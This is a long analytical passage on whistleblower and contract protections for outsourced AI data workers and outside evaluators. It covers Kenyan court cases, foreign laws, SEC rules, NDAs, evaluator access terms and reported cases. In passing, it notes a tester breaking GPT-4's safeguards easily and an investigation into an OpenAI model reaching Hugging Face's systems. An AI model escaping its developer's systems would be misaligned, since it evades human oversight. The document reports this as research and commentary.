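The developer has more money than the Kenyan firm and gave the order, but it never signed a contract with the worker. Two lawsuits by former Facebook moderators are testing whether the lack of a contract matters. Daniel Motaung sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over his working conditions, and more than 180 moderators sued in 2023 over losing their jobs. Their claims are mainly about labour rights, but any data worker suing a foreign client for retaliation would face the same question of jurisdiction.

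In the Kenya Court of Appeal case *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Meta argued that its American and Irish companies did not trade in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution did not bind them, and that Sama employed the moderators. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that the work and the alleged violations took place in Nairobi. She added that Meta earned money from Kenyan users and paid Kenya's digital service tax, and that a company today can do business in a country without an office there.

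In February 2023, the labour court refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, in *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023). In the passages that the Court of Appeal quotes, Justice Jacob Gakeri was dealing with a procedural defect. Motaung had not obtained the court permission he needed to deliver the lawsuit to companies abroad, and the judge gave him a chance to correct this instead of ending the case. Gakeri granted the permission in January 2024. JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) likewise reported that the judge thought it premature to strike out the claim. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, attributes the 2023 decision partly to Meta's extensive operations in Kenya, which seems to overstate their role.

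The April 2023 ruling in the larger case went further. Justice Nderi described the case as a dispute between employer and employee, and held that it did not matter whether the alleged violations took place in a physical or a virtual space within the court's jurisdiction. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases, so the moderators could continue in the labour court (Associated Press, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*).

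These rulings allow the moderators to sue Meta but do not make Meta liable. Nothias also reports that a labour court judge held Meta to be the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used its software to review content. This would be the most useful finding for AI raters, who often work in a developer's own tools. But on the day it ruled on jurisdiction, the Court of Appeal also set aside orders about the moderators' working conditions, according to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*. Relying on the "true employer" finding would be unwise until a court confirms it after a trial.

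Mediation failed in 2023. In March 2026 Nothias described both cases as able to go to trial. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the dispute was still going on in November. A worker who sued the developer could therefore spend four years arguing mostly about whether the court may hear the case.

A separate suit, over hate speech on Facebook during the war in Ethiopia, may help data workers more. Gathimba writes that Kenya's High Court found it had jurisdiction because Facebook operated a content review centre in Nairobi when the petition was filed. Sama ran that centre, so a vendor's workplace was enough to connect the foreign client to Kenya. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer whose model outputs are rated in Nairobi. Timing could matter, because Sama stopped the work three months after the petitioners filed. A data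 worker would be safer suing while the developer still has work done in Kenya.

A worker who won in a foreign court might still have to collect the money in California. The state's courts generally enforce final money judgments from other countries, but not if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. The developer could raise its jurisdiction argument again in California. An order to reinstate the worker would not qualify, because it is not a money judgment.

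### India, the Philippines, South Africa and Ghana

India's Whistle Blowers Protection Act 2014 covers complaints about public servants, and ten years after its passage the government had not brought it into force. The Companies Act 2013 is more useful to data workers because it requires listed companies and some others to give employees a way to report concerns, with safeguards against victimisation. A labeller at a listed outsourcing firm could use that channel, but one at a small private vendor probably could not.

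The Philippines has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Employers there may dismiss regular employees only for legally recognised causes, so a fired labeller could bring an ordinary dismissal claim. The Labor Code can also treat the client as the employer, for instance when a contractor without substantial capital supplies people to do work directly related to the client's main business. That rule might apply to a small agency that only recruits raters, but not to a large outsourcing company with its own offices and equipment.

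South Africa deals more directly with clients who retaliate through a worker's employer. Its Protected Disclosures Act has covered independent contractors and agency workers since 2017, and it makes the client jointly liable if the employer retaliates with the client's authority or knowledge. The report must concern the conduct of the worker's own employer, which would include passing on an order to falsify ratings. Reports that someone's health or safety is in danger can qualify even if no one has broken a law.

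Ghana's Whistleblower Act 2006 also covers dangers to health or safety. It lets a person report another person or an institution, not only an employer, and forbids victimisation by "another person" as well as by employers and colleagues. On paper, a labeller in Accra who reported the developer would have much stronger protection than one in Nairobi, but would still have to bring the foreign developer before a Ghanaian court.

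### If the developer were European

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers people who work for a company's suppliers and subcontractors, and its preamble includes citizens of non-EU countries. It therefore protects a Kenyan who labels data in Berlin, but it is much less clear whether it protects someone who does the same work in Nairobi for a German developer's supplier.

That worker could probably sue the developer in Germany, because EU rules generally let anyone sue a company in its home country. It is less clear which country's law the German court would apply. The default for an employment contract is usually the law of the country where the employee normally works, and for most other claims it is the law of the country where the harm occurred. Under both rules, that country is Kenya. The worker would have to persuade the court that whistleblower protection is important enough to override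 those rules. Even without that protection, the worker could report the developer through the AI Office's channel.

### Payment without protection

The SEC's reward programme does not have the same limits as the retaliation laws. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money the SEC obtains, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Daramola*. In Liu's case, the Second Circuit observed that paying foreigners for information intrudes far less on other countries than regulating their employers does. The court did not decide whether the programme applies abroad, but the SEC has paid whistleblowers who live outside the United States.

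The worker in Nairobi could therefore earn an award for the same tip that gave no protection under US law. The tip would have to help the SEC show that the developer had misled investors, and the penalties would have to exceed $1 million. The smallest possible award would then be about $100,000, far more than a data labeller would normally receive for unfair dismissal under Kenyan law. But investigations often take years, and the worker would need an income in the meantime. The best protection may be secrecy. The SEC accepts anonymous tips from people who have a lawyer, and a firm that doesn't know who reported it can't single that person out. However, the firm might guess who it was if only a few raters had seen the order.

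## Confidentiality terms and evaluators' access agreements

People who work with a developer's unreleased models or data usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Developers have good reasons to ask for one, since a leaked model or set of test questions could help competitors or criminals. But many NDAs are broad enough to cover evidence of misconduct. Someone deciding whether to report that evidence may have read the NDA but not any whistleblower statute.

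### Why an unenforceable agreement still deters

US courts often refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime to the authorities. They are less predictable when the report concerns a danger that breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold see some chance that lawsuits against genuine AI whistleblowers would fail under existing state law, but they think the threat of being sued could still discourage people.

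Suppose a rater earns $22,620 a year, the median in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, and sees a 5 per cent chance that the company will sue her if she reports a concern. Defending the case would cost $50,000 even if she won, so the expected cost of reporting is $2,500, almost six weeks' pay. She probably has nothing to gain financially, and a $50,000 legal bill could ruin her, so even a much smaller chance of a lawsuit might keep her quiet.

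Research on non-compete agreements, which restrict people from leaving for a rival, suggests that contracts can deter people even when courts won't enforce them. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) used data from a survey of about 11,500 US workers. Workers who had signed a non-compete were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states whose courts do not enforce such agreements. Reporting a danger is different from changing jobs, but people who believe a non-compete binds them will probably believe the same of a confidentiality agreement.

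The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives freelancers a protection that few of them are likely to know about. Under the Act, an individual is not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. Companies are supposed to mention this immunity in their contracts with employees and individual contractors, and a company cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from a worker whose contract omits it. However, the immunity does not clearly block a claim for breach of contract, and it does not cover reports about dangers that are legal.

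### How a client can press a vendor

A developer can also silence a vendor's workers without contracting with them directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside assessors. Some excerpts call the assessor "Supplier", which suggests that OpenAI adapted them from a general purchasing contract. Its data vendors may well sign something similar. The supplier must protect OpenAI's information by, among other things, "implementing and enforcing procedures" against unauthorised disclosure. A vendor that agreed to this would have to enforce confidentiality among its own staff, and a rater who told an outsider about a bad instruction could put the vendor in breach.

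For a vendor that gets much of its revenue from one client, losing that client would cost far more than compensating one employee for an unlawful dismissal. The developer may not have to ask for the dismissal. If it tells the vendor that it is reconsidering its suppliers after a leak, the vendor's managers can infer that dismissing the employee might save the contract. The employee would then have a claim against the vendor, but little evidence against the developer.

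### The SEC's rule against gagging

The SEC addresses this problem more directly than most regulators. Its Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one. The rule applies to any "person" who impedes any "individual", so it can protect a freelancer from a developer or a rater from a vendor. The Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation, by contrast, covers only employees.

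The SEC penalizes companies for unlawful agreements even if they have not enforced them. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing their interviews without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one who had been kept from reporting by the form. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, so an AI developer can break the rule even if it is not listed on a stock exchange.

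In the case closest to an AI testing agreement, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not approach it on their own initiative. One of OpenAI's published agreement excerpts similarly allows disclosures "required by law or court order", and none of the excerpts mentions voluntary reports to a regulator. Other parts of the agreements may allow such reports. If they do not, an evaluator who wanted to tell the SEC that a developer had misled investors could argue that the agreement breaks Rule 21F-17.

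The rule has two serious limits for AI workers. It protects only communications about securities law, so a report that a model gives working recipes for poison would not qualify unless the developer had also deceived investors. Workers also probably cannot sue under the rule, which the SEC enforces.

S. 1792, the AI whistleblower bill in Congress, would void waivers of the rights it creates. Gitau and colleagues want it to also forbid companies from impeding or discouraging reports, as Rule 21F-17 does. That would be a worthwhile addition, because a company has little reason to remove an unenforceable clause unless it can be punished for including it.

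### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. Employees who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold write that the terms would essentially have stopped former staff from ever criticising OpenAI, even based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

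In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. These requests concerned current and former employees, so a company could have granted them all without changing its contracts with raters.

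That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other terms in OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal regulators, and to give up any reward for doing so. Such terms would probably have breached Rule 21F-17 even if OpenAI never enforced them. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

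OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreements and later published its whistleblower policy. California's SB 53 now bans contracts that stop a developer's safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks. Contractors have gained much less. They rarely hold equity that a developer could threaten to take away, but they depend on getting the next project, which a developer can withhold without putting anything in writing.

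In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). They denied mishandling sensitive information and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links the researchers to the investigation of how an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems.

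Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if the researchers shared something to warn of a danger, S. 1792 would probably not have protected them, because a private safety organisation is not on its list of permitted recipients. The case also affects outside evaluators. They learn a great deal from talking to a developer's staff, and employees who fear for their jobs will tell them less.

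### What evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators' agreements changed quickly in 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, reports that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR on 15 October.

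Under the new arrangement, Anthropic gave up its veto. In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"), Сизов (2026) quotes the company as limiting its redactions to narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may publicly criticise the redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

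The table compares this arrangement with three of OpenAI's. The terms for Apollo Research come partly from a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Arrangement | Access | What the developer can keep out of the published report | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assessors, 2025 contract excerpts | Early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards | Confidential information; OpenAI must approve any publication in writing | Little without permission, since the contract terms are confidential too |
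| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Information in preset categories | Whether it considers the redactions justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable; some information from employees | How the restrictions affect its conclusions |
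| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether this affected its conclusions |

The 2025 excerpts are stricter than they first appear because they treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential, and "non-public" includes any version that OpenAI has not released. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that it gave testers early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. On a literal reading, results from an early version could stay confidential even after the finished model came out. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties except those covering trade secrets end after two years, which is a long time in AI. In practice, OpenAI has approved several critical publications,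 including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1.

Broader publication rights do not always lead to fuller reports. Anthropic could have blocked the October review but removed nothing from it, perhaps because the reviewers had seen only one internal document. For the assessment that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It redacted heavily, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but must rely on METR's account of what it means.

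OpenAI's restriction on employee conversations could matter more in a cover-up. Apollo Research cannot publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. This guards against publishing one employee's mistake or grudge. But if the agency worker in the invented example told Apollo about the order to change the ratings, and the rule covered her as well as OpenAI's own employees, Apollo could publish the information only if OpenAI confirmed its own misconduct or Apollo found independent proof. Otherwise, Apollo could at least tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

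In the same example, the evaluator found the false safety figure a few weeks before the release. Terms like Transluce's ban publishing results about internal-only models, so the evaluator could not warn the public before the model came out. OpenAI can also ask its embedded assessors to delay publication. However, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a manager had ordered the false ratings without the board's knowledge, such a committee might well stop the release. If the board already knew, the evaluator would need to go to a regulator, but the published terms deal with publication and do not settle whether an evaluator may do so.

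### When a developer withdraws access

An evaluator who loses access after criticising a developer has few legal options. In the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw partway through for any reason, including dislike of the early findings.

Transluce has better written terms. It can take a dispute about access to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can go to the committee directly if that fails. But the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and the published terms include no outside appeal. If OpenAI ended the six-week pilot early in breach of the agreement, Transluce could sue, but it would struggle to show financial loss because it is not taking payment. US courts are also reluctant to order organisations to keep working together.

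METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments either. This makes its criticism more credible, but it also means that METR's staff have no claim against the developer under S. 1792. The proposal to cover evaluators by statute would give them one. Commercial evaluators have the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. An evaluator with that much business at stake could lose far more than access if it published an unwelcome finding.

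Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The daily work is similar, but bank examiners have a legal right to be there and the bank cannot send them away, whereas METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission.

For now, publicity is probably an evaluator's best remedy. OpenAI backed down on its exit agreements after press coverage, and a developer that expelled a respected nonprofit would have to explain why. Publicity works less well against subtler pressure, such as the prospect of further work. Transluce expects to carry out a larger assessment with broader access in early 2027, on terms that are not yet final. Any evaluator in that position has a reason to soften its first report to secure the next assessment, though nothing suggests that Transluce will do so.

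### Reporting policies and clauses passed down to vendors

A developer could let contractors and vendors' staff use its reporting channel without waiting for a new law. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel, but only to their own safety staff. When the Future of Life Institute rated seven AI companies in mid-2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblower policy. A vendor's employee could not find out whether the other six would accept her report or protect her for making it.

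Some large technology companies offer suppliers a reporting channel through their supplier codes. In its code, Microsoft lists contacts for reporting breaches and promises not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith. The code of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group whose members have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, calls for the protection of "supplier and employee whistleblowers". Members must also have their direct suppliers adopt the code. But the group began in electronics manufacturing, and a data vendor may never have signed its code.

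A rater also has to know whose code applies. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI zero on disclosing how it acquires training data. The company mentioned third parties and "human trainers" but named no vendors. A worker who knows the developer only as "the client" can't use its reporting line for suppliers unless the vendor is required to pass on the address.

Developers could add a clause to their vendor contracts that lets vendors' workers report safety problems to the developer or a regulator, forbids both companies from retaliating, and requires the vendor to put the same terms in its own subcontracts. The main difficulty is enforcement, because the workers have not signed the contract and the vendor is unlikely to sue its most important client on their behalf.

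In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), workers at factories in China, Bangladesh and other countries sued Walmart for failing to enforce the labour standards it imposed on its suppliers. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled against them because the contracts gave Walmart the right to inspect the factories but no duty to inspect them, and the workers could not enforce terms that Walmart had not promised to them. A developer could avoid this outcome by expressly giving workers the right to sue, but it has little commercial reason to do so.

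A union could hold the right instead. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, clothing brands signed a safety agreement directly with unions, which could take a brand to arbitration. In 2018, one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case. Data workers' organisations could seek similar agreements with AI developers, though the clothing brands signed only after that disaster and under intense public pressure.

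Governments can also require these clauses as a condition of doing business with them. A US purchasing rule from 2017 bars federal contractors from making employees or subcontractors sign confidentiality agreements that restrict them from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators. Contractors must include the same ban in their subcontracts, and an agency can withhold payment or end the contract if a contractor violates the rule. The rule would be much more useful for AI if it also covered reports of dangers to public safety, but it would still apply only to work on government contracts.

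Contracts are a poor substitute for legislation in the United States, because the developers most likely to retaliate are the least likely to sign them, but they are more promising abroad. A worker in Nairobi probably cannot use American whistleblower law, but a developer can promise in a contract not to have anyone in its supply chain dismissed for a safety report, wherever that person works. If the contract let the worker enforce that promise in a California court, the worker would not have to show that Congress meant a statute to apply in Kenya.

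## Reported cases and surveys of outsourced AI workers

Few outsourced AI workers have gone public about a safety problem. Complaints about pay and working conditions are much more common. Most of the evidence on both comes from journalists, who usually rely on anonymous workers and often get no reply from the companies.

### Safety and legal problems

In Nairobi, employees of the data vendor Sama labelled video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to help train Meta's AI. Some clips showed people undressing, using the toilet or having sex, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*. In February 2026, workers described the footage to journalists from the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*. The newspapers were investigating with Kenyan reporters, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers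 after Meta contract ends*.

Less than two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of layoffs, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). Meta said Sama had fallen short of its expectations, while Sama said it had met every standard and that Meta had never told it otherwise. Digital Trends' *Meta's creepiest lawsuit in recent years* reports both accounts, and also that a Kenyan workers' organisation believed Meta wanted to silence the staff. The UK's data protection regulator told Meta that the situation was "concerning", and its Kenyan counterpart opened a formal investigation.

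The timing fits the workers' organisation's view, but Meta could also have dropped Sama to end the bad publicity, or for the reason it gave. Whatever the motive, the loss of more than a thousand jobs may discourage other annotators from speaking to reporters. Most of the people who lost their jobs had presumably never spoken to a journalist. No law clearly protected those who had. Kenyan law did not protect workers who told a newspaper about a client, and the EU Whistleblower Directive may not apply to work done in Nairobi.

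In September 2025, Business Insider published accounts from annotators who helped train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and who said they had come across material that is a crime to possess. The outlet interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, and 12 of them said they had encountered sexually explicit material, including requests for child sexual abuse material, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. Tangermann, in *Grok's Populi*, adds that the material included AI-generated sexual abuse of children. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of case summaries, overstates the finding by attributing the accounts of requests for child sexual abuse material to all 30 or more workers.

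AIWI's summary also says that xAI made no reports in 2024 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, while other companies made 67,000 AI-related reports. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about. xAI's lack of reports is a good reason for an investigator to ask what the company did with material its annotators flagged. It does not prove that xAI broke this law, since the workers may have been describing later months.

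In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into the social network X, and in January Grok produced a wave of sexualised images, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK watchdog, found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, according to its *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). AIWI credits the September article with triggering criminal investigations in France and Malaysia. The images themselves seem a likelier cause, because people could find them without an insider's help.

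In California, an xAI employee would have had legal protection for taking evidence of this crime to the police or a manager, but probably not for taking it to Business Insider. To get the same limited protection, a self-employed annotator would also have had to show a court that xAI was really their employer.

Nathan Labenz's is the best-documented case involving an outside evaluator. Labenz was an OpenAI customer with early access to GPT-4, and in late 2022 he asked to join the company's safety testing. He first told the story publicly after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He concluded in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he probably had not. He gave more detail in 2025 in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution.

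About two dozen people tested the model, with little guidance and no feedback on their reports. OpenAI then gave them a version it expected to refuse prohibited requests, but Labenz found its safeguards "totally trivially easy to break". His contacts at the company would not tell him how safe the model had to be before release, or when that would happen. He consulted friends who worked on AI safety and then spoke to a member of OpenAI's board, who had not tried GPT-4.

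OpenAI removed Labenz from the programme almost immediately, objecting that he had talked to outsiders, which he does not dispute. By then he had also begun working with METR, the nonprofit evaluator. He says that when he asked whether OpenAI would try to stop that work, the company replied that it would consider whom METR worked with when deciding whether to renew METR's access. Labenz took this as an overt threat. If his account is right, OpenAI was prepared to penalise METR for a report that one of METR's collaborators had made independently.

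He had no legal protection, because OpenAI did not employ him and he was not reporting a breach of the law. S. 1792, the AI whistleblower bill in Congress, would have covered him only if OpenAI had been paying him for the work. Even the version proposed by AIWI and CARMA might not have covered him, because it requires a written agreement and OpenAI had neglected to have him sign an NDA when he joined.

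Labenz was also partly mistaken about the danger. A few weeks after his removal, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with better safeguards than he had seen, and he concluded that the company had been in better shape than its silence had led him to believe. An evaluator who gets no answers may raise a false alarm, and the developer is then partly to blame. This whole account comes from Labenz alone, and he is not neutral about whistleblowing, since he donates to AIWI.

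In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to AIWI, the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the testing, including someone who had tested o3, a later OpenAI model, and METR backed up their account. US law would probably not have protected that tester for talking to a newspaper, whether or not OpenAI employed them.

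### Pay and conditions

Google contracts out some of the rating of its AI products to GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. The Nation (2025) reported that about 1,400 raters worked on the contract and that those hired through staffing agencies earned around two-thirds as much as their colleagues. In early 2025, a manager told raters at an all-hands meeting that money, days off and benefits were not "work-appropriate" subjects to share with everyone.

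Ricardo Levario, a rater, filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied on a Monday morning, and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job, The Nation reported. The Alphabet Workers Union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise. Two workers also filed complaints with the board, alleging that GlobalLogic had dismissed them for campaigning over pay transparency and workers' rights, according to Allwork.Space's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Fired as Company Clamps Down on Organizing* (2025). Google distanced itself from the dispute.

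GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of raters in 2025, and some of them believe it did so to stop them from organising. But Allwork.Space describes internal documents suggesting that the company was training AI to replace human raters, so many of those jobs might have been cut anyway. Automation less convincingly explains a dismissal that came four hours after a reply to a complaint.

Federal labour law covered Levario's complaint if it concerned the discussion of pay. The law protects private-sector employees who discuss their working conditions, whether or not they have a union (Fortune, *Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced pay complaint alleges*, 2025), but not people who are genuinely self-employed. Levario therefore had much stronger protection than Labenz or the annotators in Nairobi, although he could only bring a claim after he had lost his job. Union membership tripled after his dismissal,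 so it does not seem to have frightened his colleagues into silence.

The Facebook moderators in Kenya sued Sama and Meta over psychological harm and lost jobs. Meta then moved its African moderation work to Ghana, where conditions are even worse, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). Kenyan employment law covers the moderators' dismissal claims, but it gives them no way to stop a client from moving the work to another country.

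Self-employed labellers have even less legal protection. In March 2024, Kenyans who worked through Scale AI's platform Remotasks suddenly lost access to it, and they say it still owed them money. The Data Labelers Association, which represents them, considered suing. Scale AI told AFP that it had closed accounts because the labellers broke its internal rules, and that it had paid for all completed tasks (Casilli reproduces the article). The labellers could sue for unpaid fees, but independent contractors generally cannot claim unfair dismissal.

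The raters and moderators took their complaints about pay and conditions to a labour board and a labour court, which routinely handle such disputes. The people who saw safety or privacy problems mostly went to the press. Labenz says he would not have approached a regulator even if he had thought of it, because he did not know whom to ask or whether they would understand. Some workers may well have reported safety problems to regulators in confidence, but journalists would be unlikely to hear about those reports.

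### Who is missing from the published cases

AIWI's database, described in its *Publications*, covers 22 whistleblowing cases at frontier AI companies, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. Only one of the anonymous cases, at xAI, came from annotation workers. Most of the others came from the companies' own staff or people close to management. Yet contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, as San Francisco Public Press noted.

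Data workers could be under-represented because they are afraid to speak, but there are other possible explanations. Most raters see one answer at a time and never attend the meetings where managers decide to release a model. Reporters who cover AI companies also tend to know engineers in San Francisco better than labellers in Nairobi. AIWI selected cases that involved frontier companies and AI safety, which excludes most data workers' complaints.

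A database of known cases also makes speaking up look more effective than it is. According to AIWI, in all six named cases the whistleblower tried internal channels first and the company eventually changed something. The database would not include a rater who emailed a supervisor, heard nothing and gave up, or one who never raised a concern.

Anonymity may protect some outsourced workers more than others. OpenAI reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news articles with internal messages and documents to identify possible leakers. A search like that would cover an agency worker who uses the developer's own messaging system. A labeller on a vendor's platform would be harder for the developer to trace, but the vendor could still check who had worked on the project.

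### Surveys and interviews

Surveys can reach people who have never spoken to a journalist. The largest recent interview study of data workers is *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the labour rights organisation Equidem. A journalist surveyed workers in Kenya for AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026). AIWI has surveyed insiders at frontier developers, and its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results on Labenz's podcast.

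| Study | Who took part | How the researchers found them | Evidence about speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equidem | 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, August to October 2024 | Approached hundreds of workers | Most of those approached in Colombia and Kenya refused an interview |
| AlgorithmWatch | AI workers in Kenya; number not given | Telegram and WhatsApp groups, and direct contact | Some feared losing bonuses or shifts for disputing an automated quality score |
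| AIWI, as described on The Cognitive Revolution | Insiders at frontier developers; number not given | Private links sent through AIWI's network, and a public call | 55 per cent did not know of their company's whistleblowing policy or where to find it |

*How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that two-thirds of the people Equidem approached declined to talk, including 75 of 105 in Colombia and 68 of 110 in Kenya. These refusals may be the closest thing to a measurement of silence among data workers. Local organisers and union leaders blamed NDAs. A Kenyan labeller who did take part said he could not even tell his family about his work.

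But people refuse interviews for many reasons, including lack of time and doubt that talking will help. The claim that NDAs explain the refusals came from organisers, who campaign against these agreements, not from the people who refused. Equidem was also asking about working conditions, and a worker who won't discuss trauma with a researcher might still tell a regulator about falsified safety ratings, or the reverse. A researcher could estimate how much NDAs contribute by comparing refusal rates among workers who had signed one and workers who had not.

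The workers who agreed to be interviewed may also differ from the rest. Of Equidem's 113 interviewees, 42 worked for Meta's subcontractors, 24 for ByteDance's and 17 for OpenAI's, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. OpenAI said it had investigated the claims and found no evidence to support them (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). Equidem sensibly used pseudonyms to protect the workers, but this would make it difficult for any company to check an individual account.

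AlgorithmWatch's interviews show how a data worker could suffer for raising a concern without anyone deciding to retaliate. Vivian, a pseudonymous former worker at a US outsourcing firm in Nairobi, said that disagreeing with an automated quality assessment could affect her bonus, shifts and job security. Several workers described going "on the bench", which means staying on call without pay, sometimes for months. The firm benched Vivian and never called her back. If she had reported shortly beforehand that the quality software was marking dangerous answers as safe, she would have had great difficulty proving that the firm benched her because of the report.

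Unions and campaigners carry out much of this research. A union and an advocacy group ran the US survey of 160 data workers. The technology workers' branch of a British communications union supported Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling* (2026), on TikTok's data workers in London. The wider project spans nine countries and lets the workers choose the questions, according to Data Workers' Inquiry. This approach is useful for learning what a job is like, but it doesn't give reliable percentages.

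Recruiting respondents through unions and campaigns probably makes grievances look more common than they are, since people with a complaint have more reason to join. It may also make fear look less common than it is, because the most frightened workers avoid both unions and researchers. A random sample would solve both problems, but researchers have no list of data workers to draw one from. The vendors and platforms have the names and could commission such a survey.

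In AIWI's survey of insiders, about half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, and more than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Every respondent doubted that the government would understand their concerns or act on them. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, one insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels, and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the company's training on internal whistleblowing.

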